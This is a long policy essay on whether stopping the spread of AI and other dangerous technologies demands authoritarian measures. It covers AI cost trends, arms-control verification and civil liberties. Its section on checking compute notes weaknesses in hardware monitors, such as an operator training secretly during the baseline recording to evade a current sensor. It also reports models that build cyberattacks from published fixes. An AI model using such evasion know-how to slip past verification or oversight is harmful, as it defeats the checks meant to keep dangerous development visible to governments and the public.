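Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated the factor of six in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into one scale of capability, then tried to separate the effect of better methods from the effect of more computation. To measure the effect of computation, they compared models within three families of Meta's LLaMA models, because the models in a family share the same methods but differ in size. On average, capability rose by 0.168 points for each increase of one in the natural logarithm of training computation. Leading models also gained 0.297 points a year that extra computation did not explain. To gain that much from computation alone, a developer would need e<sup>0.297/0.168</sup>, or about six, times as much. A developer with the newer methods therefore needs about a sixth of the computation that the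 same capability required a year earlier.

This estimate is very uncertain. The three families separately give factors of about 5, 4 and 20, and the full range runs from 1 to 50. A factor of 1 means the cost never falls, while a factor of 50 implausibly reduces the cost of the $100 million capability to 32 cents after five years, so the formula should not be extended that far. Ho and colleagues also assumed that efficiency improves at the same rate for small and large training runs, but did not have enough data to check this.

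Other estimates are lower. *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025), a review by the AI research institute Epoch AI, estimates that better training techniques and data yield about a threefold saving each year, which would bring the cost in the example down to $412,000 after five years. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a famous image-recognition program from 2012, had fallen 44-fold by 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. Individual models provide a rough check. In Epoch AI's data, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, released twenty-one months after the original GPT-4, outscored it with about a sixth of the training computation, which implies a saving of at least 2.8-fold a year.

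All these figures measure efficiency in AI, and the trend may not continue. They also measure computation, not money. Hernandez and Brown point out that gains from better hardware multiply those from better algorithms, so the price in dollars should fall faster than the computation. But the final training run is only part of what a laboratory spends. According to Epoch AI, most of OpenAI's computing power in 2024 went to experiments. A group would have to pay for experiments too if it had to discover the methods itself, but it would save most of that cost if it could read about them.

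Running a finished model is also getting cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025), a study co-written by Neil Thompson of MIT, found that the price of a given level of performance on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering falls about five- to tenfold a year.

### How long the leaders stay ahead

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones shows how long a new capability stays under its developer's control. The most recent measurement, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), compared scores on 3 December 2026. The best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched the level a public closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

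Other methods give longer lags. Epoch AI found an average of four months for January to May 2026, compared with three months for 2023 to 2025. Its method counts an open model as having caught up unless the closed one is significantly better. Requiring the open model to score higher gives a lag of six months. Developers of open models may also tune them to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private tests, whose questions developers cannot see. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier, as reported in Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

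For a fixed-capability target, how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier in a particular dangerous skill matters more than their average lag. The UK's AI Security Institute tested hacking ability in mid-2026 and put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, a newer Chinese model.

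GLM-5.3 is a good example of a fixed capability spreading. In April 2026, the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish by itself. Anthropic restricted access so that trusted defenders could repair software first. Five months later, Anthropic's report *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) found that GLM-5.3, which anybody could download, also had strong abilities of this kind. Anthropic has a commercial interest in criticising a rival, but the independent measurements show a similar delay. The attacks also cost little to produce. In a test described in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the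 fixes.

The lag between data centres and home computers is somewhat longer. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open models able to run on a single consumer graphics chip trailed the frontier by a year or less. A copy of the finding on Longterm Wiki puts the lag at 6 to 12 months for a gaming chip that cost under $2,500. The lag in practical use may be longer, according to the same page, because developers are more likely to tune small models to particular tests.

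These lags measure independent development only indirectly, because people who download a model did not have to develop it. A government could stop such releases by restricting a few dozen developers, without searching private homes. But every open-weight model also has a developer who caught up, often with much less computation than the leaders. Some of these developers trained their models partly on the outputs of stronger ones, a technique called distillation. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models, so their factor of six may understate how quickly costs fall for a group that can use distillation.

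### DNA and uranium

Like the cost of AI, the cost of sequencing, or reading, a human genome has fallen rapidly. Data from the US National Human Genome Research Institute show a drop from about $95 million in 2001 to about $525 in 2022, an average factor of 1.8 a year. The pace varied widely. Between late 2007 and late 2011, new machines cut the cost from about $7 million to under $8,000, a factor of more than five a year. Over the next decade the yearly factor was only about 1.3. Fitting the simple model to the fast years would have given a predicted cost of less than a cent by 2022.

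Writing DNA (synthesis) matters more for misuse than reading it (sequencing), and the cost of synthesis has fallen more slowly. Made-to-order genes cost several dollars per letter around 2000 and less than ten cents by the late 2010s, so the price fell by a factor of roughly 1.3 each year. At that rate, the price falls tenfold in about nine years, which gives a government much longer to adjust its controls than it would have with AI.

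Uranium enrichment is different again. Companies sell it by the "separative work unit", a measure of the effort needed to separate the isotopes. A unit cost somewhat under $100 in the mid-1990s and close to $200 at the end of 2024, which is about the same after inflation. The price rose and fell with demand in between, but *g* was approximately 1 over the whole period. The one large improvement was the centrifuge plant, which uses about a fiftieth of the electricity of a plant like the wartime one at Oak Ridge. This made enrichment easier to hide, but similar improvements did not follow every year.

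The premise that the means of development become cheaper is therefore true of some technologies but largely false of nuclear weapons, the technology governments have tried hardest to control. The nuclear record is thus limited as evidence about AI, because if nuclear controls succeeded, they succeeded while the most important input stayed expensive.

### Floors, skill and frozen research

The simple model lets costs fall towards zero, but many technologies have a physical minimum. A nuclear chain reaction cannot sustain itself below a certain quantity of material, which is why Toner's garden-soil bomb is only a thought experiment. If the $100 million project had a floor of $1 million, the number of groups able to afford it would level off near 5,000 instead of passing 388,000 in the fifth year. Inspectors could perhaps keep track of 5,000 groups. AI also needs some minimum of chips and electricity.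 Nobody knows what that minimum is, but it may be very low, since the human brain runs on about 20 watts.

Skill can also act as a floor. Tacit knowledge is know-how that people acquire through practice and find hard to write down, such as how to keep a cell culture alive or notice that a machine is slightly out of balance. It does not become easier to acquire just because equipment gets cheaper. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which killed people with nerve gas in the 1990s, had money, laboratories and trained scientists, but its biological attacks are not known to have killed anyone. Khan's stolen centrifuge plans were of limited use for a similar reason.

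This barrier is weaker for AI than for centrifuges or germs. A stolen blueprint leaves out the designers' skill, but a downloaded model contains the results of that skill and works as well for a beginner as for the people who trained it. AI may also weaken the barrier in other fields. Toner cites OpenAI's conclusion, in its assessment of its Deep Research system, that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. She takes this as a sign that defensive work should already have begun. A model can explain a procedure and diagnose mistakes, though a beginner still needs practice in the lab.

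One objection is that costs fall because people do research, so a ban that also covers this research would lower *g*. Suppose that all work on more efficient AI algorithms stopped, while hardware kept improving at the rate Hernandez and Brown give for the original Moore's law, elevenfold in seven years. *g* would then be about 1.4, and the $100 million capability would cost about $18 million after five years and $10,000 after about 27. To prevent proliferation indefinitely, a government would have to stop the hardware improvements too.

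The objection is correct, but to make prevention feasible in this way, the government must ban more. Most of the research that makes a dangerous capability cheaper is done for unrelated purposes. Companies look for efficient training methods to make ordinary chatbots cheaper, and they built better graphics chips for video games. Doctors wanted cheaper sequencing to diagnose diseases. A government that began by banning one capability would end up restricting much of computer science or molecular biology, which is close to what von Neumann and Kurzweil predicted.

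Controlling research may still be less intrusive than controlling everyone who could use the results. The people who advance a field often work in known institutions and publish under their own names, while the people who could spend $12,900 on computing are almost anywhere. This is part of the appeal of proposals to restrict AI research. But a research ban can only hold costs at their level when it begins. With a factor of six, each year of delay means that a government has to watch about six times as many groups for as long as the ban lasts.

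## How much inspectors must see

Falling costs affect how many people a government has to watch, but how closely it has to watch them depends on what they are working with. Between the world wars, a spy could tell that a shipyard was building a battleship by looking at it. A steel tank in a pharmaceutical factory might be growing a vaccine or a weapon, and to find out which, an inspector has to enter the factory, take samples and read the company's records. Any government, democratic or authoritarian, therefore needs more intrusive powers to control dangerous biology than to control battleships.

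### Two properties of a technology

Vaynman and Volpe trace such differences to a technology's distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily outsiders can tell its military use from its civilian use, or more generally its forbidden use from its permitted one. This depends on what the technology looks like, whether military and civilian versions come from the same production lines, how people deploy them, and how quickly someone could convert one into the other. Integration is how widely the economy and the armed forces use the technology. It is high if the technology has many uses and each extra unit is cheap.

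If distinguishability is low, inspectors need more information to be sure that nobody is cheating. If integration is high, they see more on each visit that is unrelated to the agreement. Suppose two countries ban armed drones and send inspectors to each other's civilian drone factories. The inspectors might learn trade secrets about batteries, find weaknesses in military drones that use the same parts, and note which factories to bomb in a war. A nuclear plant is easier to open to foreign inspectors because it is separate from the rest of the economy and the army, so they learn little about tanks or aircraft by visiting it.

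Agreement should therefore be easiest for technologies that are distinguishable and niche, and hardest for those that are neither. Vaynman and Volpe call this last combination a "dead zone", because no country can safely allow the inspections that would detect cheating.

The dataset used to test this covers technologies that states have used as weapons, or to carry weapons, since about 1760. It draws on existing lists of military and economic innovations, which were checked for gaps against the text of every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010. It leaves out components such as microprocessors, along with general manufacturing methods. Some of the 24 technologies changed character over time, so the dataset has 29 episodes, each with a case study and a score of high or low for each property.

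| Type of technology | Episodes | Examples | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinguishable, niche | 2 | Early satellites, long-range rockets since 1970 | Agreements on both |
| Indistinguishable, niche | 6 | Nuclear technology, chemicals, early biotechnology | Agreements on three |
| Distinguishable, integrated | 16 | Warships, aircraft, artillery | Agreements in many cases, with restricted inspections or none |
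| Indistinguishable, integrated | 5 | Cyber weapons, modern drones, biotechnology since 1953 | One agreement, without verification |

The pattern fits the theory, but there are only five episodes, and scoring them involved judgement. Chemicals and modern biotechnology received identical scores because both have military uses that are hard to distinguish from civilian ones, and both are niche in the armed forces but widespread in the civilian economy. Vaynman and Volpe nevertheless put chemicals with the niche technologies and biotechnology in the dead zone, after studying whether military or commercial worries had mattered more in the negotiations. This is a sensible way to study the history, but it makes the classification depend on the same negotiations whose outcomes it is supposed to explain.

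Including semiconductors and high-performance computers would have made the pattern look stronger. The study's appendix scores both as indistinguishable and highly integrated, and no agreement limits either. The study excluded such technologies partly because states had seen little benefit in limiting them, so the lack of agreements is weak evidence about inspection. Some governments may now see a benefit, since these two are the main physical inputs to AI.

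### When no level of inspection is acceptable

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) presents a formal model of the conflict between transparency and security. One state might arm, and a second state monitors it and wants to stop it. In each round, the monitoring state either takes a costly action, such as an invasion, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own, or offers a division of whatever the two are disputing. The arming state decides whether to admit inspectors, whether to accept the offer, and whether to invest secretly in weapons. The investment costs something and may fail. If it fails, the monitoring state may still discover the attempt, and inspectors make this more likely. The inspectors may also learn things that would help the monitoring state in a war.

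An agreement has to meet two requirements. Detection must be likely enough to deter cheating, which sets a minimum level of openness, τ<sub>min</sub>. The inspectors must also not learn so much that their government would rather attack than keep the bargain, which sets a maximum, τ<sub>max</sub>. If spying from outside cannot achieve τ<sub>min</sub>, an agreement is possible only when

τ<sub>min</sub> ≤ τ<sub>max</sub>

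If inspectors learned nothing except whether the other side was cheating, there would be no maximum on how much the arming state could let them see, and an agreement would be possible however tempting it was to cheat. Distrust alone therefore does not prevent agreement in this model. Agreements fail because inspectors cannot check for weapons without also seeing other things.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this relates to distinguishability and integration. Suppose a state gains 30 points if it arms without being caught and loses 20 if it is caught. Inspectors need at least a 60 per cent chance of detecting it to deter it. Suppose also that the inspectors' government values the agreement at 100 points and a surprise attack at 72, plus any military advantage gained from the inspections. The agreement is safe as long as this advantage is worth no more than 28 points.

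| Type of technology | Chance of detection added per visit | Advantage gained per visit | Visits needed | Most visits that are safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinguishable, niche | 10% | 2 | 6 | 14 |
| Indistinguishable, niche | 5% | 2 | 12 | 14 |
| Distinguishable, integrated | 10% | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Indistinguishable, integrated | 5% | 4 | 12 | 7 |

In the bottom row, the inspectors need 12 visits but the other state can safely allow only 7, so there is no number that both sides would accept.

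Coe and Vaynman's clearest historical case is Iraq. Saddam Hussein's government had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, so a thorough inspection had to include them. But he also lived in them, and the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. The security office that had concealed the weapons programmes also protected him. American officials took his refusals as evidence that he had weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

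In a country with a free press and privately owned laboratories, much of what inspectors would see is already public. A closed regime has more to hide, including corruption and dissent in its own ranks. Dictatorships may therefore find it easier to monitor their own citizens but harder to let outsiders check that they are doing so. Any worldwide ban would need both monitoring and outside checks. But democracies refuse inspections too. In the early 1930s, Britain opposed them partly because they would have revealed how few military supplies it had.

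All this assumes that the inspected state can refuse. After the First World War, the Allies forced Germany to give their inspectors the right to enter its roughly 7,000 factories, many of which could make both civilian and military goods. Vaynman and Volpe cite one firm, Rhein-Metall, that produced artillery under the guise of railway work. British and French officials nevertheless thought the supervision was effective while it lasted, according to Coe and Vaynman. Even with the right to enter, inspectors had to return repeatedly and without warning, because a factory making railway parts one month could be making guns the next.

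A government has similar power over its own citizens. Two rival states will probably fail to reach an agreement on a technology in the dead zone, but a government can order the searches at home. The technology then determines how much of people's work and private lives the searches expose.

### Missiles and germs

Long-range missiles show how a technology can become easier to control. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on ballistic missiles. The Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the military, so the Americans asked to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s, the military was putting its missiles in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites. The Americans stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed to limit their missiles in the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks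 (SALT I).

Vaynman and Volpe attribute this success to the change in the rockets and say better satellites had little to do with it, while Coe and Vaynman attribute it to the satellites. (Jane Vaynman co-wrote both papers.) Silos and satellites improved at about the same time, so we cannot tell from this case alone which mattered more. Either way, each side could count the other's missiles from space without learning much else.

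Biotechnology has become harder to control. The negotiators of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention deliberately left out a standing verification system. Verification would have required inspections on Soviet territory, which the Soviet Union would not accept, and access to laboratories and companies around the world. The United States had already decided to give up its own biological weapons because it saw little military use for them, and it wrongly assumed that the Soviet Union would have little reason to cheat. The Soviet Union went on to build a large secret programme.

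Since then, genetic engineering has given biotechnology many more civilian uses, and companies have more secrets to protect. An attempt to add a verification protocol had failed by 2002, partly because of the physical nature of the technology. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) also mentions disputes over export controls and research into defences against biological attack.

Chemical weapons are about as hard to distinguish from civilian products as biological weapons are. The nerve agent sarin and a common industrial chemical, ethylene glycol, are both clear, colourless liquids. But the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, unlike the Biological Weapons Convention, has intrusive inspections. By the 1990s the chemical industry was mature and used to regulation, and it had relatively few secrets that would help a competitor. Governments persuaded it to accept inspectors, while biotechnology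 companies, whose most valuable discoveries were recent, opposed them.

### AI computing clusters

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone. Military and civilian systems may differ only in their code, and a country that let inspectors read the code would reveal a great deal about its other weapons and products. They suggest that governments regulate how people use AI instead of who has it. They admit that governments could then respond only after the damage was done, which is a serious weakness if the damage is catastrophic.

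Mark Daley, a professor and chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, is somewhat more hopeful about the hardware. A cluster of thousands of advanced chips resembles a missile silo in that it needs a great deal of power and cooling and uses chips that only a few companies can make. But it also resembles a biology laboratory, because the same cluster may serve scientists, paying customers, spies and soldiers. An inspector checking how a company used its chips could learn how it trains its models and how quickly its government could mobilise computing power in a crisis.

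Daley considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare and monitor every training run above a certain size. Both would continue to develop AI, but neither could take the other by surprise. Even this limited agreement assumes that both countries value being warned of each other's progress. A country that expected a small lead to become permanent would prefer to keep its progress secret.

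Daley claims that a better monitoring system can make agreement less likely. The data that software uses to detect forbidden training can also reveal other information. A series of routine reports might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a rival could keep the reports and analyse them again years later with better AI. The inspected country fears this and restricts what it provides. The other country then has more doubts and asks for more access, and domestic opponents of the agreement use these doubts to demand a stricter standard of proof.

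In the invented example, inspectors of a niche technology that is hard to distinguish needed 12 visits and could safely make 14. Suppose that new software raises the chance of detection per visit from 5 to 6 per cent, and the military advantage per visit from 2 to 3.5. The inspectors now need only 10 visits, but the other side can safely allow only 8, so the agreement fails. If the software had instead doubled both original figures, the inspectors would have needed 6 visits and could safely have made 7. Better monitoring therefore prevents agreement only if its ability to uncover secrets grows sufficiently faster than its ability to uncover violations. Daley gives plausible reasons to worry about this but no measurements.

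The economist Li Gan's model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) gives a more encouraging result. In the model, two countries pause frontier AI while their stock of chips keeps growing, so a secret breakout becomes faster and harder to deter. With Gan's illustrative numbers, voluntary cooperation can last almost 19 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends this to almost 32. But the model counts only the resources that monitoring uses, not any secrets it exposes, so the result applies to monitoring that becomes cheaper without exposing more secrets.

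How much certainty a treaty needs is partly a political decision. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Each number reflected how much doubt a government would accept, and Daley points out that neither came from a seismologist. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the ones that needed inspections.

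### Checking without seeing

Inspectors may not need to see the secrets at all, which is the best reply to Daley. The 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles offers a precedent. The banned Soviet SS-20 looked the same from the outside as the legal SS-25. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), inspectors told them apart with a detector that measured the neutrons from their warheads. The Americans had originally proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections, but withdrew the idea when they realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same access to American factories.

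Researchers are trying to design similar tools for AI. Many rely on a hash, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Anyone who later sees the file can check that it matches the hash, but the hash alone does not reveal the contents. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose a device that would record hashes of all data entering and leaving a data centre. Inspectors would receive only the hashes. They could later pick records at random and require the operator to submit the originals to a secure facility, which would check them without showing them to the inspectors.

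Random checks can expose even rare cheating with a small sample. The chance of finding at least one false record rises with the number of checks, just as the chance of at least one violation of a ban rises with the number of laboratories. Inspectors who check 3,200 records at random have a 96 per cent chance of catching an operator who falsifies one record in a thousand, however many records there are in total.

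Cankaya and colleagues have published a design, not a working device, meant to stop an operator from secretly sending out the results of forbidden work. It does not directly stop the work. It also requires physical monitoring of the building, in case someone installs another connection.

Other proposals put the checks in the hardware. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes equipment that could confirm that a training run met agreed rules without revealing the technical details. A more ambitious proposal would require several parties to approve a training run cryptographically before it can start, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that nobody has built a prototype. The cryptographic method in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) proves that a model produced a given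 answer without revealing the model's weights, but the developer has to disclose the architecture.

The most direct experimental evidence comes from a sensor that measures the electric current flowing into a chip but never reads the data on it. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the current during permitted work and then looked for deviations from that recording. The system flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second periods that contained forbidden training, including training that the operator had tried to disguise. However, Kimpson tested only one chip and a small model. An operator who secretly ran training while the inspectors were recording the permitted work could also prevent the system from detecting forbidden training, without setting off any alarms.

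Daley mentions another study that measured and reduced the leakage of secrets in six narrow verification tasks, but considers it unproven that a whole monitoring system could withstand a hostile state. Countries could also take the simpler step of building AI data centres away from sensitive military sites, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) advises, so that inspectors have less to see. This would make AI hardware less physically integrated with military sites, much as moving missiles to silos made them more distinguishable.

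None of these tools can find an undeclared cluster. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. As the computing power needed for a dangerous capability falls, more of the places that matter will look like ordinary offices and warehouses. Inspectors would have to search these buildings to find a cluster before they could attach a privacy-preserving device to it, and would see whatever else was inside.

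## What makes a control measure authoritarian

The argument's fourth premise is that democratic institutions cannot survive alongside control over so many people with no end date. People who say that prevention "requires authoritarian control" may mean that it requires coercion, because officials have to force somebody to stop. They may also mean that it requires violating liberal rights, such as by searching people without reason to suspect them, or that it requires a government that voters cannot remove.

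Prevention requires coercion, but coercion alone does not make a control measure authoritarian. A state that bans private nuclear weapons must be ready to seize a bomb and imprison its owner, just as a state that bans burglary must be ready to seize stolen goods and imprison burglars. A law can also be permanent without one government staying in power forever, as long as each successive government chooses to keep it. Democracies have kept laws against murder, with no planned end date, through many changes of government.

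A ban can still be indefinite if the next parliament can repeal it, because no form of government can make a ban impossible to lift. A dictator can lift one without winning a vote.

Coercion leads to dictatorship only if it violates liberal rights and the violations eventually make the government impossible to remove. Whether either happens depends on which measures a government uses.

### Six measures and four tests

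The definition of an authoritarian measure suggests four tests. Does the law specify whom officials may act against, and for what purpose? Can a court or another independent body stop them? Does the public know what officials are doing? Can a later government undo the measure? The table applies these tests to six measures, ordered from least to most intrusive.

| Measure | Legal limits | Independent review | Public knowledge | Reversibility |
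|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing of materials | Clear, if the law lists the materials | Appeals to courts | High | Easy |
| Inspection of facilities | Clear for declared sites | Warrants and appeals | Rules public, findings often secret | Easy |
| Secrecy law | Often vague | Weak, because critics cannot see the secrets | Low by design | Later release cannot restore the missed debate |
| Criminal ban on research | Only as clear as the definition of the research | Full criminal trial | High | Easy to repeal, harder to revive the field |
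| Monitoring of named experts | Good with warrants, poor without | A judge, before it starts | Low while it lasts | Files may remain |
| Monitoring of everyone | Few, since nobody has to be a suspect | Too many decisions for courts to check | Existence known, use hard to see | Hard |

Even licensing can involve force. US rules for nuclear sites required physical barriers, alarms, surveillance and deadly force when necessary, according to Diamond (1981). But these rules were public, and they mostly affected people who had chosen to work with nuclear material.

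Inspection threatens liberty more when it extends beyond declared sites. In 1967 the US Supreme Court ruled that housing inspectors need a warrant if an occupant refuses entry, but that conditions in an area can justify the warrant without evidence against that occupant. Ayres (1975), in *Policing Plutonium*, feared that courts would stretch this reasoning to allow a search of an entire city for stolen plutonium. Well-wrapped plutonium is hard to detect from outside a building, so the police would have to search inside.

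Secrecy law does worse on these tests than a criminal ban on research, although it intrudes less on daily life. Cloning a human embryo has been a crime in Germany since 1991, but scientists can read the law, argue against it in public and defend themselves in court. Under a secrecy law, someone who suspects officials of using secrecy to hide their own mistakes may be unable to find out. In the 1950s, British restrictions on publication kept the *Daily Express* from reporting construction faults at the Windscale nuclear plant, according to an account in the Robert Jungk Bibliothek's *Robert Jungk's Stand Against Nuclear Energy*.

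The warrant is the main safeguard when a government monitors named experts. A 1968 American law required police who wanted to tap a telephone to show good grounds for believing that a particular person was involved in a listed crime, that the tap would capture conversations about it, and that the suspect used that line. They also had to show that ordinary methods had failed or would probably fail. Ayres found that judges refused none of 816 applications in 1971 and 5 of 860 in 1972, a refusal rate of 0.3 per cent over the two years. He thought judges demanded very little, but the police may also have applied only when they had a strong case. Either way, the warrant left a record, without which a tap might stay secret forever.

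Ayres also worried about exceptions to the warrant requirement. A federal court had approved warrantless taps on the Jewish Defense League, an American group, because its activities had led the Soviet Union to threaten Americans in Moscow. Many plots to steal plutonium would have fitted the same exception. But independent review can also narrow a power. An appeals court overturned the decision in June 1975, shortly after Ayres's article appeared, and in 1978 Congress required warrants for most national security wiretaps inside the United States.

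Monitoring everybody is different in kind from monitoring selected people. Under a system like Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon, officials would not have to justify watching a particular person, so a judge would have nothing to assess until the software raised an alarm. The system would also be hard to remove. *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) points out that once a government has connected facial recognition to a national identity database, the combined system is difficult to dismantle even after that government has left power.

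Whether coercion violates rights depends on the technology being controlled. A government can prevent independent development without violating anybody's rights if a few licences and inspections are enough, but probably not if it has to watch every home.

### Extraordinary interventions

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists, offer another way to judge control measures in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They describe three marks of an "extraordinary" intervention:

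- It is precautionary, meaning that it restricts people because of harm that officials expect, not harm that has occurred.
- It restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product a criminal might misuse.
- It bypasses normal government, for example through an emergency declaration or an executive order.

The more of the three marks a measure has, the stronger the justification it needs. Kapoor and Narayanan also think a measure is more extraordinary if a less restrictive alternative exists, and they prefer making society more resilient to attacks.

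A control measure is authoritarian in itself only if it bypasses normal government. Aviation authorities can refuse to certify an aircraft that has never crashed, and their rules restrict honest manufacturers, but few people consider this a threat to democracy. Any policy against a catastrophe that can happen only once has to be precautionary, because waiting for the first case would be too late. It will nearly always restrict innocent people too, because nobody knows in advance who is guilty. Precaution and restrictions on innocent people are good reasons to demand strong evidence of danger, but they do not distinguish democratic prevention from authoritarian prevention.

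The essay's argument about escalation is stronger. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that a government enforcing non-proliferation of AI would have to restrict open-weight models and license new releases, and might go on to restrict where researchers can travel. They ask supporters of such controls to say in advance how far they would go. Other digital technologies with dangerous uses will follow AI, so powers introduced in response to one threat could become permanent.

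Ordinary legislative bargaining sometimes narrows precautionary controls on dangerous knowledge. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have criminalised putting any description of bomb-making on the internet. The version that eventually passed covered only people who knowingly helped a crime.

### Why some theorists expected democracy to suffer

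The fullest case that a dangerous technology would damage liberty comes from the 1970s debate over nuclear power, when American officials were considering whether to separate plutonium from used reactor fuel and recycle it. Ayres argued that this would put large amounts of bomb material into ordinary commerce. Thieves could get everything else they needed from hardware and chemical suppliers, and a single theft could be catastrophic. The official accounting system tolerated an error of 0.5 per cent, so an employee at a plant handling a tonne of plutonium a year could gradually steal 5 kilograms, roughly enough for a bomb, without anyone noticing.

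Ayres expected the government to guard plutonium with loyalty checks on workers, then informers and wiretaps, and, after a theft, mass searches and perhaps martial law. The checks had already begun at the Kerr-McGee plant in Oklahoma, where workers had to take lie-detector tests that included questions about union membership, talking to reporters and affairs with colleagues. He thought judges would be too afraid of making a mistake to resist such measures. He also thought pressure would build for an authoritarian "nuclear priesthood" to guard plutonium, which stays dangerous for tens of thousands of years, though he warned that a thief might still get through.

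Large-scale plutonium recycling never developed in the United States. Barton (1981), in *The Civil Liberties Implications of a Nuclear Emergency*, reported that high interest rates, regulatory delays and slower growth in energy demand had held nuclear power back. Many of the new safeguards were in place, and he now thought terrorism in general was a greater concern for civil liberties than nuclear terrorism. France is the better test because it has separated plutonium by the tonne and burned it in commercial reactors since the 1980s. It has remained a democracy despite considerable nuclear secrecy.

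Ayres's argument was also nearly the reverse of the argument about prevention. He feared the controls that would follow if a society *used* plutonium, so he proposed not using it. A ban can be the more liberal option when a technology has a good bottleneck. Banning plutonium recycling would have restricted a few companies with large, visible plants, while permitting it might have led to the surveillance of thousands of workers and perhaps of political groups.

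In a 1977 book, published in English as *The Nuclear State*, the Austrian journalist Robert Jungk argued that once a reactor has started, people must guard its products for thousands of years. He predicted that employers would screen workers for unstable personalities and unusual ways of life, because human error could cause a disaster. Fear of terrorism and accidents would lead governments to join their separate databases into a single system of control. He cited the case of Klaus Traube, a manager in the West German reactor industry who had come to doubt nuclear power. The secret service suspected Traube of helping terrorist sympathisers and illegally bugged him.

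*Atomare Demokratie. Eine Geschichte der Kernenergie in Deutschland* (Augustine, 2024) reviews a book by Frank Uekötter, who argues that the nuclear dispute strengthened West German democracy. Between 1977 and 1979 there were many publications, parliamentary hearings and court cases, and protesters had to develop arguments that would stand up before a judge. Germany eventually gave up nuclear power. East Germany, which had no such means of correction, carried on with nuclear power even when the scientific facts were against it. In Jungk's defence, his warnings were part of the debate that Uekötter admires, and they may have helped to prevent what he predicted.

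In 1980 the political theorist Langdon Winner asked whether a technology can require a particular kind of politics. He distinguished technologies that require certain social arrangements from those merely compatible with them, and arrangements inside the technical system from those in the wider society. He thought an atomic bomb requires a strict chain of command in any country, and that democracies have to keep this way of working from spreading into the rest of public life. He thought this was difficult because once people depend on a dangerous system, practical necessity tends to override political values.

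In *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* (2025), Sterre van Buuren concludes that nuclear-armed states could avoid much of their secrecy and concentration of power. For example, states usually let one leader order a launch because missiles may arrive within minutes, but only retaliation has to be that fast. In 1985 the United States estimated that it would have two or three days to decide whether to use nuclear weapons first if the Soviet Union attacked Europe, which is long enough to consult a legislature. Van Buuren also concludes that some damage to democracy is unavoidable, because voters cannot reverse a nuclear war once it has begun.

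The political scientist Robert Dahl wrote as early as 1953 that democratic processes did not work effectively for atomic energy policy (Arms Control Wonk, 2016). His 1985 book *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* challenges "guardianship", the old idea that a qualified minority should rule. Its supporters argue that some questions are too complicated and important for ordinary citizens, and that experts have the knowledge and virtue to answer them. In *Las armas nucleares* (1985), a lecture drawn from the book, Dahl replied that the hardest nuclear questions are moral ones, such as which targets are permissible and whether surrender could ever be better than war. He argued that training in physics or strategy gives nobody special authority on these questions and may even dull a person's moral sense.

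Dahl's reply also applies to the people who would decide which research is too dangerous to allow. Its weakness is that voters may reasonably delegate such decisions. A patient who lets a surgeon operate keeps control if they could have refused. But delegation is democratic only if voters know enough to take the power back, and secrecy about a dangerous discovery might keep that knowledge from them.

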